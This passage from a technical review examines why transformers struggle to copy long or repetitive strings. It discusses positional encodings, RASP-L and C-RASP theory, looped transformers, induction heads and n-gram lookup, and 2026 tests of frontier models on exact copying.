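which is the table of all scores at length L. The last step is to count. The score α is the share of new positions, those past the training length where the task requires an answer, at which the correct source beats every rival. A tie counts as a failure.

With RoPE, α is 1 for fetching the previous token and 0 for copying. With sinusoidal APE, α for fetching the previous token is 0.45 at length 60 and 0.34 at length 128, even though a perfect W exists.

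If W solves the training length and α is 1 at length L, then W solves length L. The new positions are correct by the definition of α, and the old ones stay correct because the causal mask prevents them from attending to the added tokens.

The main theorem concerns relative encodings, where the score depends only on distance. If the score is highest at a single distance c, every position with at least c tokens before it looks back by c, whatever the length of the input. As inputs grow, α can approach 1 only if two conditions hold. First, the required offset must settle on one value at all but a vanishing share of the new positions. Second, the encoding must be able to make the score highest at that offset with weights that solve the training length. Fetching the token five places back meets both conditions with RoPE but fails the second with ALiBi, where the score is always highest at distance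 0. Copying fails the first with any relative encoding because its offset keeps growing.

Reversal fails even earlier. In the format above with n = 5, the fourth output token needs the token at distance 7 while distance 9 is also available, so distance 7 must score higher than distance 9. The fifth output token needs the opposite, and no set of scores can satisfy both. Copying has the same conflict between strings of different lengths. A string of length 4 requires distance 4 to score higher than distance 5, and a string of length 5 requires the reverse.

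The condition that scores have a single highest value matters because, if scores kept rising with distance, the head would always pick the first token, and its offset would grow with the input without limit. Han and colleagues also find a slow wave, available to sinusoidal APE, that copies correctly at a total length of 17,665. So the theorem rules out heads with a definite preferred distance, which covers the useful cases but not every possible one.

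To compare the theory with real training, Han and colleagues took 2,625 measurements on small transformers, covering five encodings, seven tasks, three model sizes, five seeds and five test lengths from 30 to 80. Their copying task has no markers. The second half of the input repeats the first, so the offset is half the total length and grows in the same way. They used 12 different tokens, so guessing gives about 8%. Here are some of the results:

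| Encoding | Task | α at length 60 | Accuracy, one head | Accuracy, two layers with four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | five tokens back | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |
| RoPE | copying | 0.00 | 10% | 14% |
| Learned APE | first token | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned APE | previous token | 0.00 | 8% | 8% |
| Sinusoidal APE | three tokens back | 0.25 | 22% | 11% |
| ALiBi | previous token | 0.00 | 18% | 100% |
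| NoPE | first token | 0.00 | 16% | 100% |

In the one-head models, α separated success from failure perfectly. Six of the 35 combinations of encoding and task reached at least 50% accuracy on longer inputs. All six had an α of 1.00, while the other 29 had an α of 0.36 or less.

That result is limited evidence about copying, because only 15 of the 35 combinations exceeded 80% accuracy at the training lengths, and none of those 15 involved copying or reversal. The one-head models never learned to copy even short strings, as the conflict between lengths 4 and 5 would suggest. The theory shows that transformers cannot copy using one position-only head, but it does not explain why a larger model that copies perfectly up to length 50 fails at 60.

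The last two rows of the table show another limit. With two layers and four heads, ALiBi and NoPE succeed at tasks where α is 0, because content and depth give the model other ways to find the source. Content matching, which a later section covers, is the most important of these for copying. In the larger models, a low α therefore no longer meant failure, though a high α was still a good sign. The measure α also predicts accuracy no better than a rule researchers already knew, that relative encodings handle fixed distances and absolute encodings handle fixed positions. In the one-head models, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for α and 0.85 for that rule, a difference within the margin of error. Han and colleagues present α as an explanation of the rule and do not claim to improve on it. The main theorem does not cover addition, because it addresses only where to look and not how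 to combine the digits found there.

### One layer and two layers

Wen and colleagues include token content in their analysis and study what whole layers can do. Their first theorem covers shift-invariant encodings, including RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE, in which the attention score depends on the two tokens and the distance between them. They prove that no one-layer transformer with such an encoding can copy every binary string of up to five symbols.

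They give the same reason derived above, that the offset depends on the length and a single layer has no earlier step in which to work the length out. The formal statement covers one attention head followed by a linear output, without a feed-forward network. The published proof also has a gap. It compares the strings 100 and 001 after two copied symbols and treats the rest of the two inputs as identical, but the copied symbols differ, 10 in one case and 00 in the other. The exact figure of five is therefore less certain than the single-layer limitation.

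With two layers the obstacle disappears. Wen and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that uses RoPE in its first layer and copies every binary string up to a very large length. It works by position matching:

1. In the first layer, each source token divides its attention between two fixed tokens just before the string. RoPE makes the division depend on distance, so the resulting mixture serves as a label for the token's index.
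2. In the same layer, each output position forms a matching label from two fixed tokens just before the output.
3. The second layer, which has no positional encoding, finds the source token whose label matches and returns its letter.

To write the fourth letter, the model looks for the label "fourth", so the length of the string no longer matters. The construction needs at least two fixed tokens before the source and two more before the output, so as it stands it does not cover the format with one start token and one separator.

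The construction does have a maximum length, which depends on the size of the weights. If ρ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and is above 10,000, the guarantee extends to length

```
ρ² / (1000 log ρ)
```

This is about 10,900 symbols for ρ = 10,000 and about 40,000 for ρ = 20,000. As the maximum length grows, neighbouring labels become more alike, and telling them apart requires larger weights. The rotation speed also has to suit the chosen maximum. Wen and colleagues set it so that the labels turn through 45° over the whole range. At twice the maximum length the turn reaches 90°, after which the labels start to repeat. So even this hand-built solution covers a wide but limited range of lengths.

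### Why training has to be part of the explanation

Two layers are enough to copy thousands of symbols, but much deeper trained models fail soon after their training length. Wen and colleagues trained 12-layer models on binary strings of 1 to 100 symbols with RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and a hybrid of RoPE and NoPE. When one symbol was often much more common than the other in the training strings, all the models became almost perfect within that range, including on other kinds of strings, but none generalised reliably beyond it. They conclude that training, and not expressive power alone, steers transformers away from position matching. The comparison is not quite exact, because their two-layer construction uses rotation speeds picked for the purpose, and the usual speeds might not work as well.

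Sinusoidal encodings have no such gap. They allow a head that does the previous-token task perfectly at any length, but they also allow many heads that are perfect only up to length 20, and training on short inputs selects one of those.

The problem also occurs in tasks other than copying. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied finite automata, simple machines that update a state with each input symbol. One example is a switch that flips at every 1, so its state shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A step-by-step solution would repeat the same update for each symbol. A transformer can instead count all the 1s at once through attention, then use its feed-forward network to convert the count into odd or even. Transformers readily learned such shortcuts for many automata, and the shortcuts were accurate at the training length but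 generalised poorly to unseen lengths. In the switch example, this happens because a longer input can produce counts that the feed-forward network has never had to convert. When Liu and colleagues changed the training so that the model wrote out intermediate states and attended mainly to recent ones, it learned the step-by-step solution instead.

A control experiment in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* compares two one-layer models that use RoPE to fetch a token at a fixed distance, one with the usual softmax and one without it. Both did well at the training lengths, where the model without softmax reached 96% accuracy. At length 48, the model with softmax was still at 100%, while the one without had dropped to 7%. Without softmax, the training data determine the head's scores only at the distances that occur in training, and 32 rotating pairs can fit those scores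 in many ways. Training settled on a combination with small weights that fitted the known distances but had no particular peak at the correct distance. Both heads had the same rotations available, so the choice of RoPE alone cannot explain the difference.

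## Predicting from the task whether a model will generalise

An experimenter who knew which solutions training favours could predict whether a model would generalise on a task before training it. Zhou and colleagues, in the study that also trained models to count, propose a way to do this. A transformer with fixed weights amounts to a program that runs on inputs of any length, and they suspect that training tends to find programs that are short when written in a transformer's own operations.

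### A programming language for transformers

RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published in 2021, is a small language built from the operations of a transformer. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length, whose last entry serves as the next token. Some lines apply a function to each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. Others imitate an attention head. At each position, they select the positions so far that pass a yes-or-no test, such as "holds the same letter as here", and average the values found there. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a program cannot contain loops or branches.

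RASP also allows operations that a transformer would struggle to learn, such as dividing a position's index by two. Position vectors that support this for 20 positions need not support it for 50. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a restricted version, RASP-L, in which a program may check which of two indices comes first and move to the next or previous index, but may not do any other arithmetic on indices. All other numbers must be 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127.

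Their conjecture is that a decoder-only transformer, trained until it is nearly perfect on its training data, is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- **Realizability:** a single transformer, with the same weights throughout, can produce the right next token at every input length.
- **Simplicity:** a RASP-L program can express that solution.
- **Diversity:** the training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

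One can apply this to a new task by writing down the rule for the next token, given the question and any partial answer. The task is promising if each step only compares tokens or moves by one index, but not if any step has to add or subtract indices. Zhou and colleagues offer this as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that a trained model's weights resemble the program.

### Distinct tokens, repeated tokens and addition

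The program for copying distinct tokens is short. With a start marker before the string and the sign > after it, the steps are:

1. At every position, note the token just before it.
2. Take the most recent token. If it is >, treat it as the start marker.
3. Find the position whose noted token equals this one, and read the token that stands there.
4. If that token is >, write the end marker. Otherwise write the token itself.

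This program matches content using a single letter. Its only index arithmetic is finding the previous position, so it works equally well for 4 letters and 400.

On a repeated string such as `a b a b`, step 3 can match more than one position, which is the ambiguity described earlier. The program could avoid this by matching positions instead, but it would then have to subtract the string's length from the current index, or subtract the index of `>` to count the letters it has written, and RASP-L forbids both. Keeping the count as an ordinary number would not work for every length either, because these numbers stop at 127.

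Plain addition has the same indexing problem, since the program has to find where the second number starts and then look up matching digits. Writing the answer backwards makes the carry easier but does not help with indexing. Adding index hints helps by changing the task into one that has a program.

Zhou and colleagues trained models with learned APE on tasks of both kinds:

| Task | RASP-L program known? | Result on longer inputs |
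|---|---|---|
| Copying distinct tokens | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | yes | strong at length 50 after training up to 35 or more |
| Finding the most frequent token | yes | median of 50% at length 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copying strings of two symbols | no | fails at length 50 |
| Plain addition | no | no better than chance from 5 tokens past the training length |
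| Parity (is the number of 1s odd or even?) | no | no better than chance from 5 tokens past the training length |

The successes on copying and sorting cover fairly small extensions in length. The more persuasive evidence is that Zhou and colleagues could change the outcome by changing the task. For parity, they had the model write out its working. Given `a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0`, where the letters are index hints, it writes `+ c - d +`, listing the hint before each 1 and switching the sign each time. A short program can do this because each step needs only the previous sign and the next 1. With this change, all models trained on lengths up to 40 were perfect at length 50. For finding the most frequent token, they added working that looks natural to a person but needs a longer program than the task itself, and accuracy on longer inputs fell.

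The diversity condition also led to a fix for the failure on long carry chains described earlier. Addition in the usual order with index hints has a program, though a long one. Zhou and colleagues drew the length of the carry chain uniformly for each training sum, which made long chains common. The models then generalised even to longer sums with the longest possible chains.

Another experiment tests the preference for short programs more directly. The model read 20 bits and had to output 1 only if all were 1. In training, a 0 could occur only among the first 15 bits, so a model could fit the data while ignoring the last five. In testing, a trained transformer still got every answer right when the 0 was among the last five. Searching for a 0 anywhere takes one line of RASP-L, and excluding five positions would make the program longer.

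The conjecture does not predict how far a model will generalise. Finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable, so nobody can calculate how varied the data must be. RASP-L also has no complete formal definition, so a programmer who fails to find a program for a task might simply have missed one.

### C-RASP and what an ideal learner would find

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, address that last problem with a language precise enough for proofs. They extend C-RASP, an existing variant of RASP whose basic operation is counting. At each position, a program holds true-or-false values and counts. It can check which token is there, count the positions so far that have some property, add or subtract counts, and compare them. It can use positional information only through local relations,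 such as "immediately before", which apply within a fixed distance, and periodic properties, such as being at an even position.

Here is a C-RASP program that checks whether a string contains an a followed directly by a b, run on the string b a a b:

| Line of the program | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of a's immediately before this position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Is this a b with an a immediately before it? | no | no | no | yes |
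| Number of such b's so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is that number at least 1? | no | no | no | yes |

The answer is the last entry of the last line.

Real training is very hard to prove anything about, so Huang and colleagues analyse an idealised learner. For each context size n, the learner considers the transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2. Among these it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the sizes and ranks of the weight matrices, and a penalty on attention by position:

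```
penalty = sum over all heads and all distances m of (position term at distance m)²
```

The position term is the part of the attention score that comes from the two position vectors alone. The learner is restricted to transformers in which this term depends on the distance between the two positions. The penalty discourages a head from favouring distances that never occurred in training. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that it tends to have a similar effect, because randomly initialised position vectors in a wide network give position terms close to zero for most pairs of positions.

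If a C-RASP program with local and periodic positions solves a task, then provably, for every large enough context size n, a learner fitted to inputs of length up to n/2 chooses an algorithm that is correct up to length n. The program's existence keeps the lowest achievable complexity bounded as n grows, and only finitely many algorithms fit under that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some particular length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these mistakes, only correct algorithms remain. The argument does not depend on the factor being two.

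The result covers learned APE, and also NoPE if the program uses no positional information. For example, recognising even-length strings of a's needs the periodic property, so the guarantee holds for APE but not for NoPE.

The guarantee covers copying distinct tokens as a special case of a broader task, in which the model predicts each next token in proportion to how often it followed earlier occurrences of the current one. For distinct tokens alone, a guarantee about very long inputs would mean little, because a string without repeats can't have more tokens than the fixed alphabet.

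The proof that arbitrary copying falls outside this class splits an input between two imaginary people, Alice, who holds the first N tokens, and Bob, who holds the rest. With only local and periodic positions, Alice's tokens fall into a fixed number of groups, however large N is, and any later attention head treats all the tokens in a group alike. Alice can therefore send Bob one summary for each group, using C log N bits in total, where C depends on the transformer but not on N. From these summaries, Bob can compute everything the transformer does in the second half.

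If the transformer could copy any string of 0s and 1s, Bob could run it from the separator onwards and write out Alice's string without having seen it. There are 2^N strings of length N, so her message would need at least N bits. With C = 100 and logarithms to base 2, the message has about 1,000 bits for N = 1,000, which is roughly enough, but only about 1,330 bits for N = 10,000. For any C, the message is too short once N is large enough. The same argument rules out addition of n-digit numbers.

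For tasks outside the class, the learner's solutions must keep growing in depth, number of heads, weights or precision as the inputs get longer. The two-layer copier that Wen and colleagues built by hand also needs larger weights for a larger maximum length, although it uses RoPE. Huang and colleagues show that, however long the training inputs are, failure is certain once the test length is far enough beyond the training length, but this growth in the solutions does not prove that a model trained to length n/2 must fail at n.

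Their experiments trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 51 to 100 and from 101 to 150. Both APE and NoPE models could copy strings without repetition but had difficulty copying strings with it. They also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a simple finite automaton can recognise. They found programs for 13 of these and proved that the other 4 have none, and APE models generalised on the 13 but not on the 4. Only the range from 101 to 150 is a fair test, because the search for training settings used accuracy up to length 100. The agreement in that range is still impressive, given that some of the languages the models failed on look simple, such as the set of strings whose last letter other than e is b.

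The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of every short input and does not establish how long the training inputs must be (discussed in a later section). It also does not cover RoPE, ALiBi or other relative encodings.

### Does pretraining remove the limits?

Language models are much larger than the models in these experiments and train on far more varied text. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether the predictions of C-RASP still hold for them, using copying and a set of retrieval tasks. In retrieval, the model reads a string, then a query letter, and returns a neighbour of that letter. For the string e a b c a d and the query a, the answers are:

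| Task | Answer | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|---|
| Right of the first a | b | yes |
| Left of the first a | e | yes |
| Right of the last a | d | no |
| Left of the last a | c | no |

A program can check at each position whether the letter there has occurred before, so it can mark first occurrences. The causal mask hides later positions, so the program cannot determine at that position whether the occurrence is the last. If the query letter occurs only once, a program exists for both directions. Programs also exist for copying distinct tokens forwards and backwards, but not for copying strings with repeated tokens in either direction.

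Veitsman and colleagues first gave these tasks to four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a few examples in the prompt and strings of 10 to 50 characters. The results did not match the theory. Every model found right-hand neighbours more accurately than left-hand ones and copied forwards more accurately than backwards, although direction makes no difference in the theory. Forward copying of repeated strings was nearly perfect. The models did poorly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, although that task has a program. The test is weak evidence about length generalisation, because the strings are short and nobody knows which lengths of such tasks were in the models' pretraining data.

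The predicted weakness did appear on longer text. The models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler Latin. Veitsman and colleagues called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. When a copy went wrong, the error almost always started at an ambiguous token. They analysed only outputs of roughly the right length, so the finding shows where errors begin but not how often they occur. Content matching would produce errors of this kind, and the next section discusses them in current frontier models.

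To test length directly, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, which uses learned APE, on each task with inputs up to length 100, then tested it on lengths from 101 to 200. They randomly shifted the position IDs during training so that the model learned every position vector. Its accuracy stayed perfect on every task that has a C-RASP program and fell on every task without one. The difference between left and right largely disappeared.

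Veitsman and colleagues trace that difference to two kinds of attention head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token after it. An anti-induction head, as they call it, returns the token before that occurrence. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying of distinct tokens but barely affected backward copying. Disabling the anti-induction heads did the opposite. Pretraining seems to produce stronger induction heads, probably because they are useful more often in ordinary text, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever kind the task requires.

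So pretraining can make repeated strings easy to copy at moderate lengths, and fine-tuning can remove the preference for one direction. In the one model that was fine-tuned, which is small by current standards, neither removed the limit on longer inputs.

### How well the theories predict

C-RASP is one of several theories of what transformers can do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares seven of them on 19 tasks, including binary addition but not plain copying. It tests length generalisation by training models on sizes 8 to 32 and testing them on sizes up to 256, with three model sizes, nine positional encodings and five seeds. It counts a task as easy if at least one of these 135 models keeps its accuracy, adjusted for guessing, above 90% at every size.

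C-RASP did best on length generalisation, with 13 of 16 predictions correct, while no other theory got more than 10. Across all seven theories, 27 of the 34 predictions that a task would be hard were correct, compared with 33 of the 68 predictions that a task would be easy. Part of this gap comes from the choice of tasks, since 10 of the 16 turned out to be hard. But there is also good reason to expect a gap, because predictions that a task will be easy usually rest on weights constructed by hand, or merely on the absence of a proof that the task is impossible, and neither means that training will find a solution.

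A prediction that a task is hard can also be right for the wrong reason. Parity counts as hard under C-RASP because no C-RASP program computes it, but the transformers in this comparison could not even fit their parity training data, which suggests a problem with optimisation. On binary addition, accuracy at larger sizes still improved with more data and varied widely between seeds, so the obstacle there may also be learning.

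C-RASP wrongly predicted difficulty for only one task, which is close to copying. The model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token after it. No C-RASP program does this, yet 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and encoding generalised up to size 256. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* attributes the error to how C-RASP represents attention. C-RASP uses counting, which corresponds to a head that spreads its weight evenly, but a real head can compare the current token with all earlier ones and concentrate its weight on the match. A C-RASP program can imitate this lookup only if it covers every possible key in advance. For one family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter m, the program must grow at least in proportion to 2^m/m (about 52,000 at m = 20), while a single softmax head needs a width that grows only in proportion to m.

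This is essentially the "right of the last occurrence" task on which the fine-tuned GPT-2 lost accuracy. The results may differ because the successful models used relative encodings, which the theorem of Huang and colleagues does not cover, while GPT-2 uses learned APE. The inputs may also matter. Veitsman and colleagues placed every occurrence of the query in the first half of the context, so the model had to attend to distant tokens. In a random string over a fixed alphabet, the latest occurrence is usually nearby, however long the string is.

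The choice of encoding mattered throughout the comparison, and no encoding was best on every task. Relative encodings worked for the lookup task, but only NoPE generalised on checking nested brackets of unlimited depth. Predicting whether a model will generalise therefore requires knowing its encoding as well as the task.

### Programs that repeat a step

Copying repeated strings has no known RASP-L program because the offset equals the length of the string. A loop would get round this, since moving a string n places to the right is the same as moving it one place n times, and RASP-L allows a move of one place. For the string a b a, with dots for empty places, the loop runs as follows:

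```
start:         a b a . . .
after 1 step:  . a b a . .
after 2 steps: . . a b a .
after 3 steps: . . . a b a
```

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) calls a task n-RASP-L if it can be solved by repeating one RASP-L program a number of times that depends on the input length n, with some fixed processing before and after. Copying and parity each take n steps, and binary addition takes n + 1. The copying loop never compares letters, so repeated letters in the input do no harm.

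A looped transformer runs such programs by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. Fan and colleagues used NoPE and added the original input again before each round. The model produces the whole answer at once after the last round, not one token at a time. In training, they specified how many rounds to run for each example but gave no correct intermediate results. The output for a string of length 5 has to be correct after 5 rounds, and for a string of length 6 after 6, so training favours a step that works for any number of rounds.

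The training examples were all shorter than length 20. On parity, the looped model was still nearly perfect beyond length 40. On copying strings of 0s and 1s and on binary addition, it was almost perfect ten symbols past the training length, where an ordinary transformer of comparable depth failed. Repeating the block a fixed 20 times, with ordinary next-token prediction, also helped on copying and addition, but not as much.

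The test also supplied the correct number of rounds, which helped the model substantially. For copying, that number is the length of the string, which an ordinary transformer has to infer. Fan and colleagues also tried running the model up to a maximum number of rounds and taking the output with the highest confidence. On copying and addition this worked almost as well, even when the round was chosen separately for each string, because the output stayed the same for some further rounds once it was correct. On parity the output did not settle, and choosing the round for each string was less accurate. Training through many rounds also takes a lot of computing power, which Fan and colleagues lacked, so they kept to short strings.

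## Copying by matching content, and what repetition does to it

Unlike a looped transformer, an ordinary transformer copies mostly by content matching, so it does not need to work out the offset.

### The induction head

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. The head attends to tokens that came just after earlier occurrences of the current token, and it makes the model more likely to output the token it attends to. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer. On the tokens `k x m k`, the two work together like this:

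1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the vector there. The vector at x now represents "x, preceded by k", and the one at m represents "m, preceded by x".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the last k has a query that matches any token preceded by k. The key of x fits best, so x gets most of the weight.
3. The head returns the value of x, and the model predicts x as the next token.

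A single layer can't do this, because the x and the second k share no information until the first layer has copied k into the vector at x (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

Only the first step needs positional information, and it needs only a distance of one, however long the string is. Relative encodings handle fixed distances best on longer inputs. The second step compares content, so it works the same way whether the earlier k is 3 or 3,000 tokens back, apart from the gradual loss of attention weight in long contexts.

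Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training in language models of every size they studied with more than one layer. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured the fraction of its attention that each head in Llama-3-8B gives to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. About 3% of the model's 1,024 heads gave 0.3 or more, and a few gave as much as 0.98.

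There is also causal evidence that copying text word for word depends on these heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or their meanings. In its experiments, disabling the heads that copy single tokens made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

### Comparing several tokens at once

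The natural extension of an induction head is to compare the last n tokens, a stretch known as an n-gram, instead of only one. Jelassi and colleagues proved in 2024 that a two-layer transformer can copy this way, using an encoding they call Hard-ALiBi. Some of its heads see only the last m tokens, with a different m for each head. The rest see the whole context and have no positional encoding:

```
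windowed head:  score(t, i) = q_t · k_i   if t − i < m,   otherwise minus infinity
other heads:    score(t, i) = q_t · k_i
```

In the construction, each windowed head in the first layer gives equal weight to every token it can see, so it returns an average. Two averages are enough to recover a single token:

```
3 × (average of the last three) − 2 × (average of the last two) = the token two places back
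```

With n + 1 windows, the first layer can recover each of the last n + 1 tokens separately. At every position, it then stores a key listing the n tokens before that position, a query listing the n tokens ending there, and the current token as the value. In the second layer, a head with no window compares the query with every key, and the score is highest where all n tokens match. A large scaling factor then gives nearly all the weight to the best match.

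The first n output tokens need a separate rule because the copy does not yet contain n tokens to compare. The windowed heads can detect how many places back the start marker or copy marker is, and the construction uses that distance to match the first few tokens by position.

With n = 3 and the source `c a b d a b e`, the second layer's query is `d a b` after the model has written `c a b d a b`.

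| Three letters before | Letter there | Places that agree with d a b |
|---|---|---|
| c a b | d | 2 |
| a b d | a | 0 |
| b d a | b | 0 |
| d a b | e | 3 |

The match is unique, and with a scaling factor of 10 the letter e gets more than 99.99% of the weight. Comparing only two letters would have failed because the pair "a b" occurs twice.

Now take the source `f d a b c d a b e`, after the model has written `f d a b`. The query is again d a b, but two keys match it completely:

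| Three letters before | Letter there | Places that agree with d a b |
|---|---|---|
| f d a | b | 0 |
| d a b | c | 3 |
| a b c | d | 0 |
| b c d | a | 0 |
| c d a | b | 0 |
| d a b | e | 3 |

The letters c and e now get half the weight each, and a larger scaling factor does not help because their scores are equal. If the model writes e, it reaches the end of the string and stops four letters early. Writing c is correct, but the same query comes up again four letters later, when the right answer is e. By then the copy also contains `d a b` followed by c, so c gets two thirds of the weight. A model that relied on this lookup alone would keep repeating `c d a b` without ever reaching e. A tie can therefore cause both truncated copies and copies that run on too long.

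### Why the lookup reaches long strings

An alphabet of D symbols has Dⁿ different n-grams, so each extra token in the comparison multiplies the number of positions the lookup can distinguish by D. The model's size grows much more slowly. Jelassi and colleagues prove that for every length from 2n to Dⁿ, a two-layer transformer with width proportional to n log D has an error rate below the probability that a string contains a repeated n-gram. To keep many small weights from adding up, the scaling factor also has to grow, but only with the logarithm of the length.

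For random strings over 26 letters, their bound on repeats, L²/Dⁿ, gives the lengths at which at most 1% of strings contain a repeated n-gram:

| Letters compared | Different n-grams | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,576 | 13 |
| 5 | 11.9 million | 340 |
| 8 | 209 billion | 46,000 |
| 10 | 141 trillion | 1.2 million |

Matching on ten letters instead of five doubles the number of tokens to compare and multiplies the string length that the guarantee covers by about 3,400. The guarantee depends on how often n-grams repeat, so it is useless for long strings like `a b a b a b`.

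### Do trained models use it?

Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 160 million parameters on random strings of up to 50 letters. With Hard-ALiBi, the model copied almost perfectly up to 1,000 letters, 20 times the training length. ALiBi and NoPE did much better than RoPE, and their accuracy fell gradually. The accuracy of LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost immediately beyond 50 letters. These two networks compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer keeps every earlier token available for lookup.

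One test of whether the Hard-ALiBi model matched n-grams used strings with planted duplicates, in which some stretch of n letters occurred twice, usually with a different letter after it. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy began to fall with duplicates of five. On ordinary random strings, the model's accuracy was also close to that of a perfect lookup with n = 5. The best model had six windowed heads per layer, the number the two-layer construction needs for n = 5. This match may be a coincidence, since a 12-layer model could combine windows from several layers to compare longer stretches.

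If the model does compare five letters, its success at 1,000 letters is weak evidence that it can copy much longer strings. Only about 4% of random 1,000-letter strings contain a repeated stretch of five letters, but about 10% do at 1,600 letters and about 65% at 5,000. The model would start to fail often somewhere in that range, even though its positional encoding had not reached a limit. The longest string it could copy reliably would depend on the alphabet and on how repetitive the strings are.

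Whether a model learns anything beyond this lookup depends partly on its training strings. Wen and colleagues (July 2026) trained several models on random strings of 0s and 1s up to length 100. The models copied other random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings where one symbol was much more common than the other. By the same bound, comparing the last 20 symbols is enough for 99% of random binary strings of length 100, so the models rarely needed position matching during training. As described earlier, training on unbalanced strings removed this weakness up to the training length.

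### Frontier models in 2026

Wen and colleagues tested five commercial models between 11 and 14 June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. The models had to copy strings in which one letter made up 95% of the text, as well as the recursively built binary strings described earlier, at lengths from 128 to 4,095 symbols. Every model's accuracy fell as the binary strings grew, even though the longest fit well within the models' context windows.

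Their third task is closer to everyday work. The model receives 200 to 500 measurements from a simulated signal, such as the motion of a pendulum, and must write them out as a Python list. The signal repeats exactly every 2 to 10 values, so a list of 500 numbers contains the same cycle at least 50 times. Accuracy fell with length on this task too.

In the recursive strings, longer strings also contain longer repeats, so that test cannot separate the effect of length from that of repetition. To vary only the repetition, Wen and colleagues took a random block of 4 to 10 letters, each a or b, repeated it up to length 1,000, and then flipped each letter with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. A four-letter block survives unchanged 92% of the time if 2% of letters flip, but only 32% of the time if 25% do. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks survived,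 even though more regular strings have shorter descriptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro took part in the other tests but not this one.

Guo and colleagues reported similar failures in October 2026, using letters instead of binary symbols. They tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at two reasoning settings each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 with reasoning switched off. They used three kinds of strings, each 30 to 3,000 letters long: random letters, blocks of one repeated letter with an average length of about 101, and a single letter throughout. They tested 50 strings for each length and kind. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on the other two kinds.

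Qwen3.5's errors in copying 300 identical letters included one answer that ran too long, one that stopped early and one that was empty. It returned 69 empty answers out of 250 on single-letter strings, 43 out of 250 on block strings and none on random strings. Guo and colleagues count empty answers as copying failures, which is fair as a measure of reliability. But an empty answer doesn't show that the model lost its place, so part of Qwen3.5's drop may have some other cause.

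Tokenisation complicates the task. One common tokeniser turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token `bbbb`, so the model has to produce the right number of these tokens. When the length is not a multiple of four, it also has to choose the right shorter token at the end.

The two studies cover GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, but not the newer models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released. Anyone who relies on exact copying in a newer model would need to rerun the tests.

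### What the attention maps show

The pattern of failures suggested to Wen and colleagues that language models mix the two methods of copying. Repetition would not affect a model that matched only by position, while length would affect a model that matched only by content just because longer strings contain more repeats.

They looked for such a mixture in a small RoPE model that they could inspect, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second. They had trained it on unbalanced binary strings of up to 100 symbols. An attention map is a grid with a row for each position that attends and a column for each position it can attend to, shaded by weight. On a 100-symbol string that the model copied incorrectly, the first layer had two patterns:

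- Many positions attended to the markers around the boundary between source and copy. The markers are in fixed places, so they give each token a way to work out its own position, which is the first step of position matching.
- Many positions attended to a token at a fixed short distance behind them, which appears as a diagonal line. Induction heads need this step to collect the preceding tokens.

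If the second-layer head matched tokens by position, its attention map would show a single diagonal, with each output position attending to its own source token. The trained head did put weight on that diagonal, but it also put large weights on wrong tokens near it, at regular intervals. Wen and colleagues attribute these misplaced weights to stretches of text that resemble the correct one. The regular spacing might also come from RoPE, whose scores nearly repeat at certain distances, and the attention maps alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

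On a string longer than any in training, attention to the markers became patchy once the copy passed the training length, and then broke down. The positional part of the mixture therefore seems to work reliably only within the trained lengths, while repetition disrupts the part that matches content.

The maps fit the failures well, but they come from a few strings and one very small model. Attention weights show where information could flow, but not whether the output depends on it. Disabling the heads one at a time, as Veitsman and colleagues did with induction heads, would be a stronger test. For the commercial models, the mixture is still a conjecture based on their outputs.

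### Training on repeated strings is not enough

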